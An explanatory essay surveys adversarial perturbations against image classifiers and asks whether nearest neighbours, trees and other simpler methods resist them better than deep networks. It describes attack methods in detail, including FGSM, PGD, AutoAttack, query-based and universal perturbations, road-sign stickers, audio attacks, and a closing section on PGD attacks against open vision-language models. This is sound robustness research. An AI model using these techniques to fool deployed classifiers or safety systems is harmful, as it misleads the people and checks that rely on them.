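# Adversarial perturbations in deep learning, and whether simpler statistical methods resist them better

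## The problem and the claim about simpler methods

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by search, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known early case used AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of deep learning with its 2012 results on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took ImageNet photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for a slight change to each one's pixel values that would make AlexNet label it "ostrich". The search succeeded every time. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person (the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), and the team picked the published examples at random rather than choosing the most convincing ones.

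Whether adversarial perturbations expose a flaw in deep networks that older, simpler statistical methods don't share depends heavily on what one means by a "small" perturbation and a "robust" method.

### Classifiers, networks and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For a colour photograph, the numbers are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark of ten kinds of object, has 3,072 such values, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes, and an image's margin is its distance to the nearest part of that boundary. An adversarial example like the AlexNet ostrich exists wherever a correctly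 classified photograph has a small margin. The boundary may still be far away in most directions, so random noise is a poor way to find such an example.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class based on the total. A neural network arranges many such sums in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In his lecture notes *Neural Networks* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls a network deep if it has more than three layers, counting the input as the first. By that count, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, is a two-layer network. The layers between the input and the last layer compute new features of the image, and the last layer does something close to linear classification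 on those features.

A "simpler statistical method" is a classifier without learned layers of representation, such as a linear model, a nearest-neighbour rule, a kernel machine, a decision tree, or an explicit model of probability density. Such a method can store more numbers than a deep network. The nearest-neighbour rule gives an image the label of the closest training image, so on CIFAR-10 it has to keep all 50,000 training images, or about 154 million numbers, while the deep network AlexNet has about 60 million weights.

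Training a network means choosing its weights. A loss function scores how bad an answer is, and the gradient lists a slope for each adjustable number, which is how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly against its slope, recomputes the slopes and repeats. This is efficient because the chain rule of calculus gives all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. The same backward pass can compute slopes for the pixels while the weights stay fixed, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to make the answer worse. Anyone with access to the network can do this with roughly the computation of one training step on one image.

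### How large a change, and how many survive it

Write the perturbation as v, with one component for each of the d input values. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways:

$$\|v\|_2=\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2+\dots+v_d^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty=\max_j |v_j|$$

The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value (loosely, to any one pixel). The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its value is meaningful only if the norm is specified. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker shift each intensity by up to eight steps.

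One budget converts into the other by a short calculation. An attacker who uses the full eight steps on all 3,072 values produces a change of L2 length

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.4\times 0.0314\approx 1.74$$

*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) sets its L2 budget this way. The L-infinity budget describes a cube around the image, and the L2 budget describes a ball of radius 1.74 that contains the whole cube and touches it only at the corners. An attacker with the L2 budget can do everything the L-infinity attacker can, and can also leave three quarters of the values alone and move the rest by sixteen steps each. So no classifier can score better against the L2 attacker than against the L-infinity one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, less than a third of 1.74. Hagai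 and Weiss checked by eye that changes of length 1.74 do not alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, which is reasonable, but they understate the attacker's extra freedom when they describe these changes as only slightly different from the L-infinity kind. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the same conversion turns a per-pixel budget of 0.3 into an L2 budget of 8.4, which allows an attacker to switch 70 pixels from black to white, a change that is hard to call imperceptible.

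With the budget fixed, two kinds of accuracy follow. Take N test images x with true labels y, and let the bold **1** stand for one if the statement in braces is true and zero if it is false. For a classifier f,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)=y_i\}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|v\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+v)=y_i\}$$

where p is 2 or infinity. The minimum gives the attacker the choice: a single bad v anywhere within the budget, and the image scores zero. At a budget of zero the two formulas agree, and as the budget grows robust accuracy can only stay level or fall. Hagai and Weiss illustrate the difference with four points and two straight boundaries. Both lines sort all four points correctly, so both have a clean accuracy of 100%, but one line passes within the budget of one point and has a robust accuracy of 75%.

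Researchers can't test a deep network on every perturbation v, so they run an attack and measure the fraction of images the network still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

### Three claims, and who makes them

Critics of deep networks tend to conflate three claims: that deep networks are brittle, that only deep networks are brittle, and that simpler methods are less brittle. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, every method could be brittle, but some simple ones could still be much less brittle than deep networks.

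Even the early defenders of deep learning did not dispute that deep networks are brittle. Hagai and Weiss put the robust accuracy of almost all leading image classifiers close to zero when they are trained in the standard way.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and probably the best-known critic of the field, makes this claim and no more. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, calls deep learning systems "easily fooled" and observes that four years of active research since Szegedy and colleagues had produced no robust solution. One of his examples, lightly defaced stop signs that a network reads as speed limits, is close to the ostrich case. Another, yellow and black stripes that a network takes for a school bus, is a different failure, since nobody started from a correctly classified picture and changed it slightly. In a footnote he adds that deep learning's predecessors had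 similar problems, and cites a neural network of the 1980s that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". This extends the complaint to older neural networks, but not to support vector machines or decision trees. He wants hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules over abstract symbols, and does not recommend the simpler methods as a cure. He concedes that symbolic systems on their own have often been brittle too. He also writes that all statistical techniques suffer when their assumptions fail, which makes it hard to cite him in support of the simpler ones.

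The claim that only deep networks have this fault is harder to trace to a named author. It appears mostly in objections from people who thought it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues may have encouraged it a little by writing that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, that points very close to a training image get the same label, does not hold for deep networks. A reader could easily take this to mean that kernel methods were safe. But they reported no tests of kernel methods, and they did report adversarial perturbations for plain linear classifiers.

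Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). In them, he asked what adversarial examples would look like for any other classifier. "Someone should try this for a support vector machine," he wrote. (A support vector machine looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, usually after a kernel function has mapped the data into a higher-dimensional space.) He thought it entirely possible that any method using a high-dimensional feature space was vulnerable to similar attacks. David Choi, a colleague in the audience, wondered whether high dimension alone might explain the effect.

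Eight years later, in a 2022 lecture, Shalizi still left the question open. He offered three candidates for where the fault lies: deep networks specifically, any system with very many parameters trained by gradient descent, or any accurate high-dimensional classifier with many classes. He also said he had seen no comparable studies of support vector machines or random forests (a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees). That remark concerns a neighbouring puzzle, the odd features on which networks rely, and he calls a link between the two puzzles plausible but unestablished. The remark is not a claim that nobody had attacked a support vector machine. He still describes his notebook page, *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, last updated July 2025), as a placeholder.

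Other work claims more firmly that a simpler method does better. Hagai and Weiss argue that modern adversarial training, which finds new perturbed inputs at each step and trains the network on them, still falls short of the plain nearest-neighbour rule. The advantage they report for nearest neighbours appears when they average the results under the two norms, and they do not advocate classifying images by comparing raw pixels, because its accuracy on clean images is too low. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports that nearest neighbours held up much better than an ordinarily trained network on MNIST, though an attack designed for nearest neighbours succeeded against them.

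### The early reply

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the main answer to the critics within about a year, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They objected that people had often read the results as a flaw in deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". They called the criticism "somewhat misguided" because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists such perturbations, while a shallow linear model cannot. A linear classifier's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it cannot be flat around each training image and also take different values at different images. A network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that does both, though they admitted that ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn such a function. They also conceded that switching to a strongly nonlinear model family, such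 as radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a stored centre, can reduce the vulnerability.

Zachary Lipton argued more broadly in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, an article for the website KDnuggets, that nearly all machine learning algorithms are susceptible. He suggested that setting one feature to an extreme value in a logistic regression with thousands of features can flip the label, and that a person who looks at only a few features may not notice. In a decision tree, switching one binary feature can send an example down the wrong branch at the last step. These are thought experiments, and the extreme value in the first would exceed any sensible L-infinity budget. Lipton partly acknowledges this by noting that pixel values, unlike many features, have fixed limits. He also gives a version closer to the ostrich examples, in which a small shift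 in a feature is enough because the feature carries a very large weight. Goodfellow followed with an article for the same site, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, in which he listed the idea that deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods as a misconception. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2022) made the general point in a statistics journal, *The American Statistician*, writing in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that logistic regression and tree-based models are vulnerable as well.

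This reply refutes the idea that only deep networks are vulnerable, since one linear classifier with adversarial perturbations is a counterexample. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that simpler methods are less vulnerable. A simpler method could be vulnerable and still require a perturbation ten times as large to fool it, and showing that logistic regression can be fooled is not evidence about nearest neighbours. Comparing how vulnerable methods are requires measurement, and there are at least three things to measure.

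### What "more robust" can mean

One method may resist adversarial perturbations better than another by having higher robust accuracy at a given budget, by losing less of its clean accuracy under attack, or by having a provable margin. A provable margin guarantees that no change below a certain size alters a given prediction.

These measures can disagree even for a trivial classifier. One that labels every input "cat" scores 10% on ten equally common classes, with or without an attack, whatever the perturbation budget. It is useless as a classifier, even though its accuracy doesn't drop under attack and its predictions have an infinite margin.

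These measures of robustness also disagree in real cases. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with the 8/255 budget, Hagai and Weiss found that the accuracy of nearest neighbours fell from 75% to 59% on average, while that of an adversarially trained network, tuned separately for each pair, fell from 93% to 73%. The network has much higher robust accuracy. Nearest neighbours lost slightly fewer points, 16 against 19, but results varied so much from pair to pair that a three-point difference is weak evidence. The two methods kept nearly the same fraction of their clean accuracy, 78% for nearest neighbours and 79% for the network.

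The nearest-neighbour rule has an advantage in provable margins, because its guarantee follows from distances that are easy to compute. If the closest training image of the wrong class is farther away than the closest one of the right class by delta, no change of L2 length below delta/2 can flip the answer. A deep network usually has no guarantee that is as easy to check, but it may still be safe at distances where nobody can prove it. The nearest-neighbour guarantee may also cover too short a distance to matter, or apply to too few of the test images.

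## How a perturbation is found and how robustness is measured

There are two ways to write the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. An attacker can look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label,

$$\min_{v}\ \|v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+v)\neq y,\ \ x+v\in[0,1]^d$$

or can fix the budget and look for the change within it that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\ L(x+v,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+v\in[0,1]^d$$

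The condition on x + v keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image. The size of the smallest change is the image's margin. The largest loss shows whether any change within the budget causes a misclassification, provided that the loss is highest at a misclassified image whenever the budget allows one. Some loss functions don't meet this condition. Both problems are too hard to solve exactly for a large deep network. A poor search overstates the margin in the first problem and robust accuracy in the second, so both errors make the classifier look more robust than it is.

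### From L-BFGS to a single step

Szegedy and colleagues worked on the smallest-change problem. They chose a wrong label l in advance, such as "ostrich", and replaced the strict requirement that the network answer l with a penalty for not answering it:

$$\min_{r}\ c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^d$$

The method takes in the image x, the label l, and the network's loss with its gradient with respect to the pixels. It then runs box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose minimiser that estimates the curvature of a surface from its last few gradients and keeps every value inside fixed limits. The number c sets how heavily a large change is penalised, and an outer search reruns the minimiser with different values of c. The output is an image close to x that the network labels l. The team wrote that they looked for the smallest c that works. This is probably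 a slip, because c multiplies the size of the change, so the largest c that still produces the label l would give the smallest change. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but the loss of a deep network is not.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later kept this form but replaced the loss with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. In 2022, Li and colleagues still counted Carlini and Wagner's attack among the strongest.

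L-BFGS is slow, because every value of c needs a full minimisation with many backward passes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one backward pass in total:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method uses the image, its true label and the budget epsilon. It computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, then moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by exactly epsilon, up if the slope is positive and down if it is negative. It uses only the sign of the slope because an L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately. If the loss were linear, it would increase most when every pixel moved as far as allowed in its uphill direction, however gentle the slope. Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step of length epsilon along the gradient itself. For logistic regression, the method finds the exact worst case.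 In a deep network, the slopes at the original image may no longer hold at a distance of epsilon, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is designed for speed, not to find the smallest possible change.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take several smaller steps and recompute the slopes after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

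$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here alpha is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel. PGD takes the same inputs as the fast gradient sign method, plus a step size and a number of steps, and returns the last image it reaches. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the run from several of them.

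Take an input with two pixels, a and b, both at 0.50, with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.06. Let the loss be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score, so that the label flips once the loss rises above zero, and suppose that

$$L(a,b)=a-10\,(b-0.53)^2-0.58$$

The slope for a is always 1, and the slope for b is −20(b − 0.53). To keep the numbers simple, we start from the input itself, where the loss is −0.089.

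1. The slopes are 1 and 0.6. Both are positive, so both pixels go up by 0.06, to (0.56, 0.56). The loss is now −0.029 and the label is still right.
2. The slopes are now 1 and −0.6, so a goes up and b goes down, to (0.62, 0.50). Pixel a has moved 0.12, which is over the budget, and the projection pulls it back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the loss is +0.011, and the classifier is wrong.

The fast gradient sign method would have jumped straight to (0.60, 0.60), where the loss is −0.029, and failed.

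PGD can fail too. In this example, b keeps alternating between 0.50 and 0.56 and never reaches the best value, 0.53. If we change the constant in the loss from 0.58 to 0.595, PGD never finds a loss above −0.004, although the loss at (0.60, 0.53) is +0.005. Anyone relying on the attack would then wrongly conclude that the input is safe.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. The conjecture was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered its robust accuracy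 from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The same tests lowered the reported accuracy of other networks by much more.

Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures partly on its fixed step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, halving the step size to 0.03 takes b from 0.50 to exactly 0.53.

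### Attacks without access to the model

All of these attacks need the network's weights for the backward pass. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, a single gradient takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 pixel values. *Prior Convictions* (2018) treats query attacks as gradient estimation. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

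If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns only which side of the decision boundary a point is on. The attacker can still start from an image with a wrong label and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target network. The attacker trains a substitute network, finds images that fool it, and hopes they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their perturbations also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the MNIST training images. But transfer is usually a weaker test than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under the strongest direct attack. Reporting only the transfer test would have overstated its robustness by 18 percentage points.

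### Why a failed attack proves nothing

One successful perturbation shows that a classifier is vulnerable at that image, but a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a perturbation that exists. The most common reason for such a miss is gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial perturbations.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They distinguished three causes: steps that had no derivative or were numerically unstable, randomness that made a single gradient misleading, and chains of computation so long that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large.

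To get past a step with no derivative, such as an image filter whose output is close to its input, the attacker runs the real filter on the forward pass and treats its output as equal to its input on the backward pass. If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. With such attacks, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less, within the perturbation budgets that the defences' designers had chosen.

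Masking can also arise by accident. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right class. When that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the slopes round to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss in which the scale cancels out, the difference of logits ratio:

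$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where the z are the scores and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third largest. One defended network in their tests kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to its clean accuracy of 93.52%. Against Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss, it kept 0.00%.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) still found zero gradients in networks trained on voting data, and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The loss formula needs a third score, but these networks have only two classes, so the fix was a modified version of the loss.

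There are warning signs. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- attacks without gradients beat attacks with them;
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds perturbations that gradients miss;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

These signs can expose a bad evaluation, but an evaluation without them may still be bad. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, built a counterexample that passes the checks even though its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Another test is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them, and the results were comparable, which suggests that the real gradient had been of little use to the attacker.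 Plotting the loss around an image can also help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that the loss curve of an attack is a poor guide to a network's robustness. Durgule recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images for each of three small networks trained on greyscale pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were trained adversarially, at L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average final losses differed by only 0.052, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

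The comparison of loss curves is weak evidence because the attacks used a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks have similar robust accuracies (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar curves are to be expected. The finding about gradient directions is better supported. At the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although they were about equally robust at that budget, so an erratic path is not proof of weakness. The study covers one small architecture, and its robust accuracies are upper bounds because it did not use a stronger set of attacks than PGD.

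### AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation

Because each attack can miss perturbations that another would find, Croce and Hein combined four into a package with fixed settings, called AutoAttack. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the new loss and targets nine likely wrong labels in turn. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

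They ran the package on 49 published models that had no random component. Measured robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for 8. Using diverse attacks mattered a great deal, because a single attack could do much worse than the best one. The largest gap on any model was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

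AutoAttack is still the standard tool, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench uses it. But a result reported under that name may not come from the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as too weak to threaten the models under test. To save computing power, it also cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used only 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, and the smaller sample adds a standard error of about one percentage point. Such results may be good enough to compare models within one paper, but comparing them with leaderboard results is risky.

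Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test. An adaptive attack is a stricter test, because its designer studies the particular defence and targets its weak point. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others that includes using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks and checking that each one has converged.

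Adaptive evaluations are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they attacked, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common mistake in those evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the original ones and used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

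A recent case supports them. Some defences give the network a second, "dummy" output for each class. Training steers perturbed cats towards "dummy cat", and the system then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". AutoAttack pushes the image away from "cat", the image lands in "dummy cat", and the final answer is still right. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, pushed away from both outputs at once. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the measured robust accuracy of one such defence fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. (A chart in the same paper gives somewhat different figures, but the drop is large there too.)

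### Classifiers with no gradient to follow

Several of the simpler methods have no useful gradient by design. If a pixel changes slightly, the closest training image almost always stays the same, so the output of a nearest-neighbour rule is flat except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. A decision tree compares one value at a time with a threshold, so its output is flat in the same way. Because the slopes are zero, PGD has no direction to move in, and the robust accuracy measured with it is close to the clean accuracy whether or not the model is robust.

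A deep network with a similar property shows how large the error can be. The network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make its scores jump. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB, which depends on gradients, fooled the network on none of the images it had classified correctly, leaving its accuracy at 79.28%. Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

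AutoAttack is a poor test for trees and nearest neighbours for the same reason. Three of its four attacks need gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs scores that change gradually. If the classifier returns only a label, Square Attack amounts to guessing. An alternative is to attack a smooth stand-in, such as a vote in which closer training images count for more, and then test the perturbed images on the real classifier. This again gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

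For a decision tree, an input's exact margin can be computed geometrically, because each leaf covers a box in the input space. Suppose a leaf with the wrong label covers all inputs with a above 0.53 and b below 0.46. From (0.50, 0.50), an attacker has to raise a by just over 0.03 and lower b by just over 0.04, which is an L-infinity distance of 0.04 and an L2 distance of 0.05. The margin is the smallest such distance over all wrong-label leaves. In a forest, the boxes from different trees overlap, and the number of combinations can grow too quickly to check them all.

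For nearest neighbours, let p be a training image of the right class and q one of a wrong class. The perturbed input u = x + v is closer to q than to p when

$$2\,u\cdot(p-q)<\|p\|_2^2-\|q\|_2^2$$

which is a linear condition on v. For each q, the attacker looks for the smallest v that meets this condition for every p of the right class, and standard solvers can do this exactly. The smallest answer over all q is the margin. On CIFAR-10 that means up to 45,000 problems per test image with 5,000 conditions each, though the distance guarantee for nearest neighbours rules out many of them in advance.

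The choice of attack can therefore determine whether a simple or a deep method appears more robust. If a study uses an exact search for perturbations against a nearest-neighbour classifier and AutoAttack against a network, any error will favour the network. Using PGD against both instead favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, and can overstate its robust accuracy by as much as its entire clean accuracy.

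## What perturbations have done to deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on MNIST digits are more informative than their paper's best-known result, the AlexNet photographs. They compared adversarial perturbations of the digits with random noise and tried each perturbation on several networks.

### Small perturbations and larger noise

The team trained two plain networks with two hidden layers each. Both classified every training digit correctly and got about 1.6% of the test digits wrong. The team then searched for the smallest change to each training digit that would cause an error, and the search succeeded on every digit. They measured the distortion as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared pixel change. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the average distortion was 0.058 for the smaller network and 0.065 for the larger one. For an image of 784 pixels,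 a distortion of 0.063 is an L2 length of about 1.8.

Random noise did far less damage. The team added Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.1, over 50% larger than the perturbations, both networks still classified every training digit correctly. With a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the perturbations, people can hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

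For these networks, the direction of a change matters much more than its length, and random noise of this size almost never points in a harmful direction. This helps explain how networks with such small margins can do well in ordinary tests, since nobody picks the test images by searching for the worst direction.

The noise comparison is less informative about where the harmful inputs lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they form pockets of extremely low probability near almost every image, "much like the rational numbers" among the real numbers. A flat decision boundary close to the image in one direction would give the same result, because random noise spreads over all 784 dimensions and moves the image very little in any one direction.

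The team also tested whether each perturbation depended on an accident of one network's training, by giving each set of perturbed digits to the other networks. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits perturbed against the larger one, but the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of those perturbed against the smaller. A third network, whose first layer had learned to reproduce its input rather than to classify it, misclassified at most 2.7% of either set.

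Perturbations built against linear classifiers transferred better, partly because they were larger. Fooling one linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.1, and the same perturbed digits fooled the three networks 35.9%, 27.3% and 9.8% of the time. Gaussian noise of the same size gave those networks error rates of 0%, 0% and 0.8%.

The team also split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other, then perturbed the test digits. Each network got about 2% of the unperturbed test digits wrong. Perturbations from a network trained on the other half raised this to between 5.1% and 8.2%, which is too small to be the "relatively large fraction" the paper claims. The effect became large only when the team scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, which raised the error rate to between 22%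 and 50% across the two halves and to at least 96% between the two networks that shared a half. Gaussian noise of that size left the error rate below 3%. The harmful directions therefore depend partly on the training images, but much of the effect remains when the networks share no training images.

### One perturbation for many images

Szegedy and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that works on most images. Their method starts with a perturbation v of zero and goes through a set of photographs. If a photograph keeps its label when v is added, the method finds the smallest extra change that would move it across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and projects v back inside the size limit. It repeats this until v changes enough labels.

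They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, and then added it to 50,000 photographs they had not used to compute it. It changed the predicted label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of these photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. These figures include label changes on photographs that the network had already got wrong, so they do not convert directly into robust accuracy.

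An attacker can compute an effective perturbation from a small set of photographs and without access to the exact network being attacked. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of the network's labels on new images. Another, computed against VGG-19, changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks tested.

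Further training on perturbed images helped only a little. The team trained the most vulnerable network for five more passes through the data, adding universal perturbations to about half of the images. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7%.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) applied the same idea to image-captioning networks. A single attack, which can be applied to any image, alters 7 of the image's 577 patches and produced the attacker's chosen caption 94–96% of the time. Because the attack is limited by the area it changes, this result is not comparable with results under an L-infinity budget.

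### Road signs and speech

A perturbation on a physical object has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes a search that allows for this variation. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier give a wrong answer chosen in advance in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers are easy to see, so this perturbation is small only in the area it covers.

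Three months later, a reply stated its main finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Unlike a classifier, a detector first has to find the sign in a whole street scene. But the stickers came from an attack on a classifier, so the experiment tested whether that attack transferred to detectors. An attack designed for the detector might have succeeded. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute and notes that attacks that work digitally often fail in the physical world. It proposes putting a sticker with dots on the camera, which avoids tampering with every object the camera might see.

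In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's speech-to-text network DeepSpeech. With full access to the network, they could take any recording and make a waveform over 99.9% similar to it that DeepSpeech transcribed as any phrase they chose. The attack worked every time when the waveform went straight into the program. If it were played aloud, the loudspeaker, room and microphone would each alter the sound. An earlier attack, Houdini, could only produce phrases that sounded like the original. Its designers thought speech was much harder to attack than images, which Carlini and Wagner's result contradicted.

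### Open models that answer questions about images

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which a language model uses to write the reply. If the weights are public, an attacker can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, as with a classifier.

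In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (December 2025), Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos ran PGD against two open models that were not new at the time, LLaVA-1.5-13B and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Each model answered 500 questions about photographs.

| L-infinity budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.4% | 42.8% |
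| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues concluded that Llama was the more robust of the two because it lost fewer points at large budgets, but this is weak evidence. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on the full set of questions, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap between that figure and theirs mainly to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompts. Llama's accuracy also rises from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grows from 8/255 to 128/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack, which ran for only 5 to 30 steps, must have missed perturbations that exist.

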